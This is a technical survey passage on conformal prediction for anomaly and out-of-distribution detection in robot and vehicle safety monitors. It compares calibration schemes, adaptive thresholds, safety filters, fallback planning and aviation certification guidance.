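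Calibration data were scarce here too. For familiar tasks on the real arm, each calibration set had 12 runs, apparently including failures, but the band can be calibrated only on successes. At the overall success rate of just over 60%, about seven of the 12 would be successes. Park and colleagues use 70% of the successes, or about five, to set the band's width, but a 15% level needs at least six.

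### Flagging unreliable imagined futures

A safety filter checks each action a policy proposes and replaces it if it would lead to an unavoidable failure. A latent safety filter does this by using a world model to predict what would happen next. The model may wrongly predict a safe outcome for an action unlike those in its training data. In a simple driving example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a world model predicts that a car enters an unfamiliar danger zone and then jumps to a safe position.

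Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, treats uncertain futures as failures to avoid. Several networks predict the next state, and the score is how much they disagree. To calibrate the threshold, they summarise each run by a high percentile of its scores, usually the 95th. When they used the maximum instead, a single noisy score could determine the threshold, which ended up so high that the filter missed many OOD transitions.

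The percentile gives a weaker guarantee than the maximum. With probability at least 95%, no more than 5% of the steps in a new normal run exceed the threshold. A normal run of 200 steps can therefore contain ten flagged steps and still satisfy the bound. To guarantee no flagged steps, the filter would have to use the maximum.

Seo and colleagues tested the filter on two tasks with blocks:

- **Pulling out the middle block of three, in simulation (100 calibration runs).** Over 1,000 starting positions, the policy failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with a filter that ignored uncertainty and 20% with UNISafe. UNISafe overrode far more actions than the other filter (38% against 7%), and 8% of runs ended without success or failure, compared with 1%.
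- **Jenga with a real arm (30 calibration runs).** The robot replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed. It collapsed again in 82% of the replays with the filter that ignored uncertainty, and in 8% with UNISafe. Here both percentages in the guarantee were looser: with probability at least 90%, no more than 10% of a normal run's steps exceed the threshold.

Seo and colleagues describe the conformal bound as an assurance about one component, the detection of unfamiliar transitions, so it doesn't cover these failure rates. The filter also relies on the world model and on a learned estimate of which states are safe, and either can be wrong even when the disagreement is low.

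### Successful runs as the definition of normal

STAC, FAIL-Detect and Park and colleagues' monitor all calibrate on successful runs, so their null hypothesis is that the new run resembles past successes, not that its inputs are in-distribution. If a policy drops one can in 50 under ordinary conditions, the monitor is supposed to flag those failures even though they are in-distribution. A successful run with a green towel may be OOD, but flagging it counts as a false alarm in these experiments.

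The bound still holds for this narrower null because, if all runs are exchangeable, the successful ones are exchangeable among themselves. A new successful run therefore sets off an alarm with probability at most ε. But most alarms can be false when failures are rare. One of Xu and colleagues' policies succeeded in 98% of its can-moving runs, so a monitor that flagged 5% of the successes and caught every failure would raise more than twice as many false alarms as correct ones.

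### When new runs differ from the calibration runs

A new task can break exchangeability. Park and colleagues calibrate on familiar tasks and test on unfamiliar ones, and say that exchangeability then holds only approximately. For the unfamiliar kitchen tasks, the balanced accuracy of 0.97 implies an average false-alarm rate of at most about 6% per run, well below the nominal 15% to 25%. The towel experiments show that a change of conditions can also push the false-alarm rate above the nominal level.

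The score is more likely to exceed a constant threshold at some point in a longer run. If a task takes twice as long as in calibration and its two halves behave like independent normal runs, a false-alarm rate of 5% per run becomes 9.75%. A time-varying band has a related problem, because most successful runs have ended by the later time steps and few scores are left to set the band there. Park and colleagues fill in the missing scores by repeating each run's last one.

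Ward and colleagues point out that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operator behavior can also make later runs differ from the calibration runs.

The monitor can also change the data. A monitor that only raises alarms can't affect a run before the first alarm, so the bound on that alarm still holds if the robot then stops. If a person instead repositions the object and lets the robot continue, the rest of the run no longer resembles the calibration runs, and the bound doesn't cover later alarms. A safety filter can alter a run from its first steps. UNISafe's calibration runs were recorded without the filter, so its bound doesn't automatically apply to runs in which the filter overrides more than a third of the actions.

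## Adapting the threshold when normal conditions change

When normal conditions drift with wear, load or the season, a fixed threshold can end up flagging most normal inputs. Updating the threshold from recent data can correct this, but a failing bearing can raise the scores as slowly as normal drift does, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

The size of a change is also not enough to tell whether it is harmful. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital model that predicts sepsis from patient records. A shift towards younger patients is harmless, because the training data contain many of them and their risk is easier to predict. A shift towards patients much older than those in the training data is dangerous. So is a new microbe that causes especially severe illness in children, even if the mix of ages stays the same.

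An engineer who knows how a particular plant drifts can build that knowledge into the score. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) calibrates the rise in an anomaly score instead of the score itself, which makes the detector less sensitive to slow shifts. However, the detector can then detect a lasting failure only when it begins, and may miss a gradual one altogether. AnDri, the detector in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025), keeps several normal patterns and compares new data with the most similar ones, which suits a machine that moves between a few operating modes.

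### Giving recent data more weight

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give each calibration score a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how closely they expect it to resemble the live score. The p-value becomes

p = (1 + total weight of the calibration scores at least as large as the live score) / (1 + total weight of all calibration scores).

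If every weight is 1, the weighted p-value equals the ordinary p-value. For slow drift, the weights can decrease with age, for example 0.99 for the latest calibration score, 0.99² for the one before it, and so on.

The false-alarm rate for a normal live input is then at most

ε + (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ),

where dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the scores changes when the live score and the i-th calibration score trade places. The measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.

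The proof picks a position in the list at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and swaps the live score with the score there. The positions with extreme scores hold at most a share ε of the total weight, so the live score would land in one of them with probability at most ε if swapping did not change the scores' joint distribution. A swap with position i adds at most dᵢ to this probability. For exchangeable data, every dᵢ is zero, so the usual bound still holds with weights.

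For independent but drifting inputs, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the i-th input and the live input. Suppose drift in normal conditions adds at most 0.0001 to this distance per input. With weights that fade by a factor of 0.99 per input, the extra term is at most 2 × 0.0001 / (1 − 0.99), or 2 percentage points. With a factor of 0.999, the bound rises to 20 points because older data count for more.

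However, faster fading raises the smallest possible p-value. Weights that fade by a factor of 0.99 per input never add up to more than 99, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/100, however long the record. The extra term also takes time to shrink after a sudden change. It can still be 37 percentage points 100 inputs after the change and 5 points after 300.

Barber and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on two and a half years of Australian electricity data, using prediction intervals that should miss 10% of the values. Ordinary conformal prediction missed 14.8%, and the weighted version missed 11.0%. When they shuffled the data to remove the drift, the miss rates were 10.1% and 9.2%.

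An engineer cannot calculate the extra term from the data. The term depends on how the distribution behind each past score differs from the distribution behind the live one, and only one score has been observed from each. Temperature readings of 20.1 and 20.4 degrees, for example, could come from the same distribution or from two that never overlap. Pooling neighbouring readings would help only if they shared a distribution, which is unknown. Barber and colleagues argue that rough knowledge, such as expecting slow drift, is enough to choose sensible weights. They leave open whether data can ever show that the loss is small.

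The bound limits the probability of an alarm whatever has moved the live distribution, so it limits the detection of faults as well as false alarms from drift. Suppose a fault shifts the distribution by 0.0001 per reading and every reading joins the calibration set. If the weights decay by a factor of 0.99 per reading, a detector with a nominal rate of 5% flags any one reading with probability at most 7%.

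### Steering the alarm frequency

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the level ε instead of the weights. Applied to a detector, their rule uses a working level εₜ for input t and then sets

εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + γ(ε − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the detector raised an alarm and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, each alarm lowers the working level by 0.0095 and each quiet input raises it by 0.0005, so 19 quiet inputs cancel one alarm.

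The working level cannot stray far. Below 0 the threshold is infinite, so no alarm is possible and the level can only rise. Above 1 every input sets off an alarm and the level falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Over T inputs, the level changes in total by γ times the difference between Tε and the number of alarms. Because this total is limited, so is the difference:

|share of inputs flagged − ε| ≤ (max(ε₁, 1 − ε₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

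This bound holds for every sequence of inputs, but it is loose over short periods. With a starting level of 0.05, γ = 0.01 and T = 1,000, the bound is 0.96/10, or 9.6 percentage points, so the share of inputs flagged can be anywhere from 0% to 14.6%. The bound falls to one percentage point after 9,600 inputs, or eight minutes of video at 20 frames a second.

Gibbs and Candès designed the rule for prediction sets, where errₜ records whether the set missed the true value. They tested it on share-price volatility. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, a method with a fixed level missed far too often during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method kept its error rate near the 10% target. A forecaster needs that steady error rate, but a detector given the same prices should have reported the crisis.

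### A sensor that fails for good

The long-run bound applies to all alarms, whether or not the inputs are normal. For example, a detector might have 999 fixed calibration scores, ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.01. If its sensor breaks and every later score exceeds all the calibration scores, every later p-value is 0.001. The detector raises six alarms in a row, which lower the working level to −0.007. It then stays silent for 16 inputs, raises another alarm, and from then on raises one every 20 inputs.

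The detector raises 55 alarms over 1,000 inputs from the broken sensor, a rate of 5.5%. At 20 readings a second, the operator sees about one alarm a second, as in normal operation. During the silent stretches, the detector cannot raise an alarm for any input, so it would also miss another fault.

A larger step size gives a tighter bound on the alarm frequency, but it also makes the threshold adapt to a failure faster, so the burst of alarms is shorter.

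| Step size γ | Limit on the distance from 5% after 1,000 inputs | Alarms in a row when the sensor fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 95 points | 52 |
| 0.005 | 19 points | 11 |
| 0.01 | 9.6 points | 6 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 points | 1 |

The failure still shows in the working level, which stays near zero instead of around 0.05, and an engineer could set a separate alarm on that. This sign may disappear if the detector also refreshes its calibration scores, because it then compares new readings with the broken ones. If a sensor got stuck and every reading had the same high score, a detector that calibrates on the latest 999 readings would flag it 50 times and then never again, even at a constant level of 5%.

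*The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) argues that, in general, the mechanism that holds the alarm rate at its target also absorbs slow change, whatever the cause. It cites an experiment in which the observations of reinforcement-learning agents drifted continuously. When the drift was below a sharp limit, the agents' monitors treated it as normal variation, and fragile systems collapsed before any detector raised an alarm.

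*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tested fixed and adaptive thresholds on a language model that narrows ten possible answers to a set, which should omit the right answer 10% of the time. When the stream of questions shifted towards philosophy, sets built with the fixed threshold omitted the right answer 48.6% of the time, and a monitor using that threshold raised an alarm. Sets built with the adaptive threshold, which is continually adjusted, omitted it 10.7% of the time, compared with 10.1% without the shift, so their error rate gave almost no sign of the change. A system can use the adaptive threshold for predictions and the fixed one for alarms.

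### Learning the weights from forecast errors

In *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026) also use weighted p-values, but they learn the weights as the data arrive. Their monitor relies on time-series foundation models, which are large forecasters pretrained on many kinds of signal, so it needs no training on the monitored machine. At each time step, the forecaster uses at least 52 past readings to predict the next 15, so each new reading has 15 earlier forecasts. The monitor computes a weighted p-value from the error of each forecast and takes the median.

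The learning step relies on p-values for normal data being spread evenly between 0 and 1. After every ten readings, the algorithm sorts the latest ten p-values and measures how far they are from an even spread, using the Wasserstein distance, which here is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves. It then changes the weights slightly to reduce this area. If recent p-values are too low, it moves weight towards past scores at least as high as the recent ones, which raises the p-values. The weights must add up to more than 99 so p-values as low as 0.01 remain possible.

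Each weight belongs to an age, such as "24 readings ago", so the monitor can learn cycles in the errors. But the algorithm cannot distinguish low p-values caused by a real fault from those caused by poor calibration, and it corrects both. Martinez Gil and colleagues report that the monitor detects the start of an anomalous stretch and then quickly adapts to it. They consider this an advantage because it reduces alarms.

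A sensor stuck at a wrong value could trigger only very brief alarms. The monitor starts with a weight of 1 on each of the last 99 scores. If the forecast errors jump but don't keep growing, the p-value is at least 0.01 for the first faulty reading, 0.02 for the second, and so on, so a 5% threshold flags at most five readings. The forecaster also adapts, because its context of 52 readings soon contains only the stuck value, which it will probably then predict correctly.

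The main tests used seven public collections of single signals, including web-service metrics, spacecraft telemetry and stock data. The table gives the average share of normal readings flagged and, in brackets, the average gap between that share and the nominal threshold, in percentage points.

| Forecaster | Learned weights | Fixed calibration set | Fitted normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
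| Chronos | 7.7% (2.5) | 11.1% (3.8) | 12.3% (7.5) |
| TTM | 8.2% (2.9) | 12.0% (4.4) | 12.8% (8.1) |
| TiRex | 8.4% (2.5) | 10.7% (3.8) | 11.9% (9.0) |

Martinez Gil and colleagues used the anomaly labels to pick the thresholds with the best detection scores, so an operator without those labels could not have obtained these exact rates. The rates also vary widely between collections. With Chronos, the monitor flagged 0.3% of normal readings in one collection and 7.4% in another.

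The point-adjusted F1 score was 0.91 with Chronos and 0.86 with the fixed calibration set. This score counts a whole anomalous stretch as detected if the monitor flags at least one reading in it, which favours a monitor that raises an alarm at the start and then adapts. When each reading was scored separately, the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.36 with Chronos and 0.31 with the fixed set, where 1 is perfect.

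In a simulation, the mean of a signal jumped by one standard deviation every 500 readings, until it was 11 standard deviations above its starting point. The p-values stayed close to uniform, closer than with a fixed calibration set or with equal weights on the last 2,000 readings. Every new level counted as normal in this simulation, but a sensor whose error grew in the same steps would produce the same data and therefore the same p-values.

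The theory does not fully cover the algorithm. Martinez Gil and colleagues take their false-alarm bound from a theorem by Barber and colleagues that requires weights fixed in advance, but the monitor's weights depend on earlier scores. Even if all 15 p-values were valid, their median would have to be multiplied by nearly two to be valid under any dependence. To combine several signals, the monitor merges their p-values with Fisher's method or an uncorrected harmonic mean, although signals from one machine are rarely independent.

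### Adapting to mild shifts and reporting severe ones

A detector with a fixed reference set, such as that of Liu and colleagues, does not come to treat faults as normal, but it will eventually report any lasting drift that moves the scores enough. WATCH is designed to adapt to harmless drift while still reporting other drift. It replaces the p-values in a test martingale with weighted p-values.

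Suppose half the calibration images show roads by day and half show roads at night, but 90% of the car's live images are now from night. WATCH weights each calibration score by how common that kind of image is now, divided by how common it was in the calibration set. Night images get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and day images get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If the network's errors are always larger at night, the unweighted p-values now average 0.30 instead of 0.50, and a martingale that bets on low p-values grows. The weighted p-values are still uniform, so a martingale that uses them doesn't grow.

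WATCH estimates these ratios with a classifier trained to distinguish recent inputs from calibration inputs. A second, ordinary martingale runs on the inputs alone, and the reweighting starts when this second martingale's wealth passes a set level. If the main martingale also raises an alarm, WATCH diagnoses a shift in the inputs too extreme for reweighting. If only the main martingale grows, WATCH diagnoses a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, as with the new microbe.

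The main martingale scores prediction errors, so it needs the true outcome after each prediction. A radar might supply the true distance in the braking system, but many learned components have no comparable source of true outcomes.

Prinster and colleagues tested the harmless case on a survey of medical spending, where they changed the mix of people after 500 of 3,000 test cases. The prediction intervals still covered at least 90% of the true values, as intended. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway, and WATCH did not. They then brightened small photographs by increasing amounts:

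- With the mildest brightening and more than half the images untouched, only the ordinary martingale raised an alarm.
- With moderate brightening and 40% untouched, WATCH's wealth rose but stayed below the alarm level.
- With the strongest brightening and 30% untouched, WATCH raised an alarm.

When the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, WATCH took an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases to raise an alarm on three data sets. Ordinary martingales were about as fast, so the ability to adapt added little delay here. The method from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model*, which tests the error rate directly, took 537 to 803 cases on the same intervals.

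The usual martingale bound on the probability of ever raising a false alarm holds for WATCH only if the estimated ratios are exactly right, so an alarm can also mean that the classifier estimated them badly. The proof also requires that the next input not depend on the order of the values before it, though it may depend on which values they were. Independent inputs meet this condition, but video frames don't, because each frame most resembles the one just before it. Prinster and colleagues added the condition in the fifth version of the paper, after a review of the theory with the AI model Claude Opus 5 showed that it was missing.

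WATCH also stops adding to its calibration set once reweighting starts, to save computing time. Its later p-values therefore depend on one another, as they do with any fixed calibration set.

In principle, WATCH could miss a sensor that fails permanently. If the broken readings look like nothing in the calibration set, an accurate classifier gives nearly all the weight to the live score and almost none to the calibration scores. Because the live score always ties with itself, the weighted p-value is then little more than the random number WATCH uses to break ties, and the main martingale stops growing. The test with brightened photographs did set off an alarm, but 30% of the images were unaltered, so the old and new images still overlapped. An engineer could cover the case without overlap by raising an alarm whenever the live input takes up most of the total weight.

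## From an alarm to a safety decision

An alarm from any of these detectors means an input looks unusual. The machine must then brake, hand over control or carry on, and the right choice depends on whether the input puts it in danger.

### Unusual inputs that do no harm

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) object in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* that OOD detectors treat every unfamiliar input as a threat. The co-authors include Kaur and Yang, who developed CODiT and the memory-based detector.

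Lin and colleagues use the cartpole, a standard exercise in which a controller pushes a cart left and right to balance a pole on it. A run is safe if, for 20 time steps, the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart stays within 2.4 units of the centre. They trained a small neural network as the controller, then changed the gravity, the pole's length or its mass. Many of these changes made the runs very unlikely under the training distribution, but the safety margin stayed high. The controller performed well with different pole masses and less well with stronger gravity and some pole lengths.

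However, Lin and colleagues know which changes were harmless because they simulated them. Nobody has run that simulation for an input that a car encounters for the first time. In that case, an OOD alarm is still a reason for caution, because the component's test results may no longer apply.

### Forecasting a violation

Lin and colleagues' own monitor predicts whether the machine is about to break a stated safety rule. The engineer writes the rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on signals over time. For a car that must stay more than c metres from every obstacle, the safety margin is

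ρ = (smallest distance to any obstacle over the next five time steps) − c,

and a negative ρ means a violation. A neural network predicts the next five positions from the last five, which gives a predicted margin.

The monitor then makes an allowance for forecast errors. If 90% of past forecasts overestimated the margin by at most 0.25 metres, a predicted margin of 0.2 metres triggers an alarm and one of 0.3 metres does not. Adaptive conformal prediction keeps adjusting this allowance so that it covers about 90% of forecast errors. Worse forecasts therefore increase the allowance and cause more alarms, whereas in an anomaly detector such adaptation can silence the alarm during a lasting fault.

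The long-run guarantee limits how often the forecast error exceeds the allowance. A violation can be missed only when this happens, so missed violations make up at most about 10% of all time steps in the long run. With the settings used in the tests, the limit over 200 steps is 20.5%. If violations are imminent in only 5% of steps, the monitor could miss every one and still satisfy the bound. A separate theorem bounds the average probability of safety directly, but it covers only runs in which the monitor never predicts a violation.

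The monitor also needs the true positions of the machine and all obstacles. In the braking system, the network gets the distance to the obstacle wrong, so this method would need another source for that distance, such as radar.

### Two simulated cars

Lin and colleagues tested the monitor on two simulated cars. One was a small F1Tenth racing car that used 21 LIDAR rays to steer through a square of hallways 1.5 metres wide. For the OOD runs, they removed some of the rays or added noise. The other was a race car on a two-lane track. Its controller was trained with one other car on the road, then tested with up to five.

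Each cell in the table gives the share of violations that the monitor warned of (recall), the share of alarms that were correct (precision), and the average warning time in steps, with a maximum of five.

| Method | Five LIDAR rays missing | Strongest LIDAR noise | Up to five other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast alone | 0.48, 1.00, 2.9 | 0.79, 0.97, 4.0 | 0.82, 0.71, 4.2 |
| Ordinary conformal allowance | 0.56, 0.85, 3.1 | 0.90, 0.79, 4.5 | 0.90, 0.67, 4.5 |
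| Robust conformal allowance | 0.45, 0.87, 2.8 | 0.63, 0.87, 3.6 | 0.77, 0.71, 4.1 |
| Adaptive allowance | 0.56, 0.92, 3.1 | 0.96, 0.61, 4.8 | 0.97, 0.54, 4.9 |
| Adaptive allowance and retraining | 0.94, 0.76, 4.8 | 0.98, 0.79, 4.9 | 0.98, 0.59, 4.9 |

With up to five other cars, the adaptive allowance raised recall from 0.82 to 0.97, but almost half the alarms were then false. Retraining was meant to recover some of the lost precision. The monitor saves the stretches it predicted badly, trains additional forecasters on them, and picks the forecaster that best fits the current motion.

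Retraining helped most with five rays missing, where adaptation alone did no better than the ordinary allowance. But the retrained forecasters had already learned from runs with missing rays, and were trained with 80% of the weight on runs that ended in a crash. The recall of 0.56 is more relevant for a car that encounters the fault for the first time.

In 2024, Zhao and co-authors applied robust conformal prediction to this kind of monitoring. The method fixes the allowance in advance and makes it large enough for any shift up to a chosen size. If at most 10% of forecasts may fall outside the allowance, the shift must be smaller than 10% in total variation distance, because a larger shift could push more than 10% of the errors past any finite allowance. Lin and colleagues estimated shifts of 14% to 45%, including 14% and 16% for runs under training conditions, so the robust guarantee did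 not apply in any of their settings.

This does not explain the robust method's low recall. Its allowance should be at least as large as the ordinary one, so it should cover at least as many forecasts. In ordinary hallway runs it covered 41%, compared with 92% for the ordinary allowance, and it also did worse in every other setting. Lin and colleagues do not explain why. It seems plausible that they miscalculated the allowance, so the table is weak evidence against the robust method.

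### Guarantees on missed alarms

An engineer who has examples of unsafe situations can bound the rate of missed alarms instead of the rate of false alarms. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, calibrate on unsafe situations, so the null hypothesis becomes "this situation is unsafe". The score can be any prediction of safety, such as the predicted distance to the nearest car.

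Suppose an engineer has recorded 19 unsafe situations, and the system raises an alarm whenever the predicted distance is no greater than the largest distance predicted for those 19. The system misses a new unsafe situation only if its predicted distance exceeds all 19. If the new situation and the recorded ones are exchangeable, this happens with probability at most 1/20. Luo and colleagues recommend about 30 examples for a 5% limit on missed alarms, because very small sets cause many false alarms. They prove that, with nine examples and the same limit, any rule based only on the order of the scores must flag at least half of all safe situations.

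Luo and colleagues tested the method on recorded drives, using an existing program to forecast how other road users would move. With 50 to 70 unsafe examples from the nuScenes data set, the missed-alarm rate stayed within the bound, and the system flagged well under 1% of safe situations. For a robot gripper, a 5% limit on missed failures led to false alarms on 11% of successful grasps, and a 10% limit led to 4%. When they replaced the gripper's score with random numbers, the bound still held, but the system flagged 90% to 95% of the successful grasps.

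Like the bound on false alarms, this one holds on average over calibration sets. Luo and colleagues compare it with a classical bound that holds with a stated confidence. By their formula, the classical bound requires at least 460 unsafe examples for a 5% limit and 90% confidence. If the examples are independent and the threshold is the largest of their scores, the Beta distribution gives the same limit and confidence with only 45.

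The method's guarantee does not cover unforeseen hazards, because it assumes that new dangers are exchangeable with the recorded ones. If all the recorded dangers involve other cars and the forecaster does not track fallen trees, the system may miss every tree. No warning system can bound its misses for every possible hazard without raising alarms almost constantly, since an unknown hazard might produce the same readings as an ordinary drive. An OOD detector might flag a fallen tree as unfamiliar, but this is not guaranteed. An engineer can run both systems and act on either alarm. The bound for known dangers still holds, because the OOD detector can only add alarms.

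Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, bound the rate of missed alarms over whole robot runs. A person watches the robot and stops any run that becomes unsafe. The system then raises an alarm when the robot's state is close to a recorded stopping point relative to its distance from known safe states. In one simulation, a small drone crashed in 52% of its runs. With 25 unsafe runs for calibration and a 20% limit on missed alarms, at most 10.4% of all runs (20% of 52%) should become unsafe without a warning. None of the 50 test runs with the warning system ended in a collision.

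The proof requires an alarm only by the moment the person would have stopped the run, so it does not guarantee any earlier warning. The person can get one only by stopping runs while a crash is still avoidable. The bound also applies only to the same control policy under the same conditions.

### Planning the escape before the alarm

A correct alarm can still lead to an accident if the response is unsafe. A delivery drone that lands as soon as its camera system fails may come down on a busy road. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) therefore describes a controller that always has an escape plan ready.

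One method extends model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. At each step, the controller makes two plans that begin with the same action. The first continues the task. The second is an escape plan, which uses only sensors that do not depend on the neural network and must reach a state where the machine can remain safe without the network, such as standing still. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the machine follows the escape plan it made while the network was still reliable.

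Keeping an escape available changes how the machine behaves before any alarm. In one simulation, a drone slowed down before a road until it found a plan for landing on the far side. Another version looked for an escape only after its vision failed, and it crash-landed on the road.

Sinha and colleagues calibrate the monitor with a version of Luo and colleagues' method. They run trials in the new conditions and record the detector's score the first time the network's error exceeds a tolerance in each trial. If m trials contain such an error, the probability that a new run breaks a safety limit is at most

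δ + 1/(m + 1) + TV,

where δ is a risk level that the engineer chooses. TV is the total variation distance between the situations in which the first large error occurs during calibration and during use. The bound also requires:

- an accurate model of how the machine moves, with disturbances such as wind staying within known limits;
- backup sensors that always work;
- an escape plan that exists at the start of the run.

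TV is generally unknown, but it is zero if conditions do not change and the engineer records the trials with the same controller, switching to the escape plan whenever the network's true error exceeds the tolerance.

The main test used an aircraft taxiing in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. A network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. Its 40,000 training images all came from clear mornings, but the weather could turn bad during a test run. The aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line, and the escape plan was to brake to a stop. The monitor used an autoencoder's reconstruction error as its score. The experiment used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing.

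The share of large errors the monitor missed stayed within the bound at every risk level. Even at a total risk of 5%, the aircraft almost never stopped when the network was working within its tolerance. At a total risk of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. Over 80% of the runs the monitor interrupted would otherwise have ended in failure. The rest would have been safe without the stop, although the network had usually made a real error.

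The monitor was calibrated on runs from the same mix of conditions as the test runs, so its calibration data included the bad weather that was missing from the network's training data. The safety limit also covers only leaving the runway. An aircraft that stops on the runway may block others, and the method does not let it resume taxiing.

### When most alarms are false

When OOD inputs are rare, most alarms can be false even at a false-alarm rate of 1% per window. Suppose one window in 1,000 is OOD, and a detector with this false-alarm rate catches 95% of OOD windows. Among 100,000 windows, it raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about 91% of its alarms are false.

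Even fewer alarms indicate danger. If about two thirds of OOD windows were dangerous, as in Cai and Koutsoukos's test with painted lines, only about 6% of alarms would indicate real danger. Such a detector might reasonably slow a car a little, but it should not trigger emergency braking by itself.

Procedures that control the false discovery rate directly limit the expected share of alarms that are false. The best known is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Hennhöfer and colleagues include in their software. It takes a batch of m p-values and a target α, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. With a cut-off of kα/m, the expected number of false alarms among m inputs is at most kα, which is a share α of the k alarms.

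For the 100,000 windows and a target of 20%, catching the same 95 OOD windows would allow about 24 false alarms instead of 999. The p-value cut-off would be about 0.00024, which requires at least 4,200 calibration scores. The score must also rank those 95 windows above nearly all normal ones. With only 1,000 calibration scores, the procedure can raise alarms only if it flags at least 0.5% of the batch, so it would usually flag nothing when 0.1% of windows are OOD.

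Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure remains valid when independent inputs share a calibration set, but the proof does not cover overlapping windows from one drive. The procedure also needs the whole batch of p-values before it can flag anything, and a moving car cannot wait for later windows. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that online versions, which decide on each input as it arrives, are more conservative because they cannot use future p-values.

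A batch with a low false discovery rate can still contain many false alarms. If a long stretch of fog produces 1,000 correct alarms, a 20% target allows 250 false ones elsewhere in the same batch. This may be acceptable when engineers review a fleet's recordings overnight, but not when a car brakes at every alarm.

### What aviation guidance asks for

Aviation guidance uses the operational design domain, the conditions under which a learned component is allowed to operate. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, list altitude, lighting and weather among its possible parameters. According to their summary, certification guidance requires monitoring environmental conditions during operation and checking that operating conditions match the training distribution. The second requirement is close to OOD detection.

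Monitoring the stated conditions can be much simpler than judging images. In the braking example, a rain sensor could raise an alarm as soon as precipitation passed 20, without a neural network. It would not detect misleading lines painted on the road, because they are not a weather condition.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) report in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also requires developers to demonstrate, before deployment, complete coverage of the operational design domain, with no critical gaps. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA notes that a function approved for one airport may need new approval for another, in which case the developer has to examine how the limits of the domain change and collect data to cover the difference. A conformal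 monitor would probably need new calibration data for the same reason.

EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II*, a research report rather than a rule, includes OOD inputs in its safety assessment. It also discusses runtime monitoring for a system that detects air traffic visually.

The rules are still developing. In response to the EU's AI Act, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (November 2025) reported that the public had three months to comment. EASA's paper for a September 2026 conference (EASA, 2026) still referred to the specifications and Issue 03 of the concept paper as proposals.
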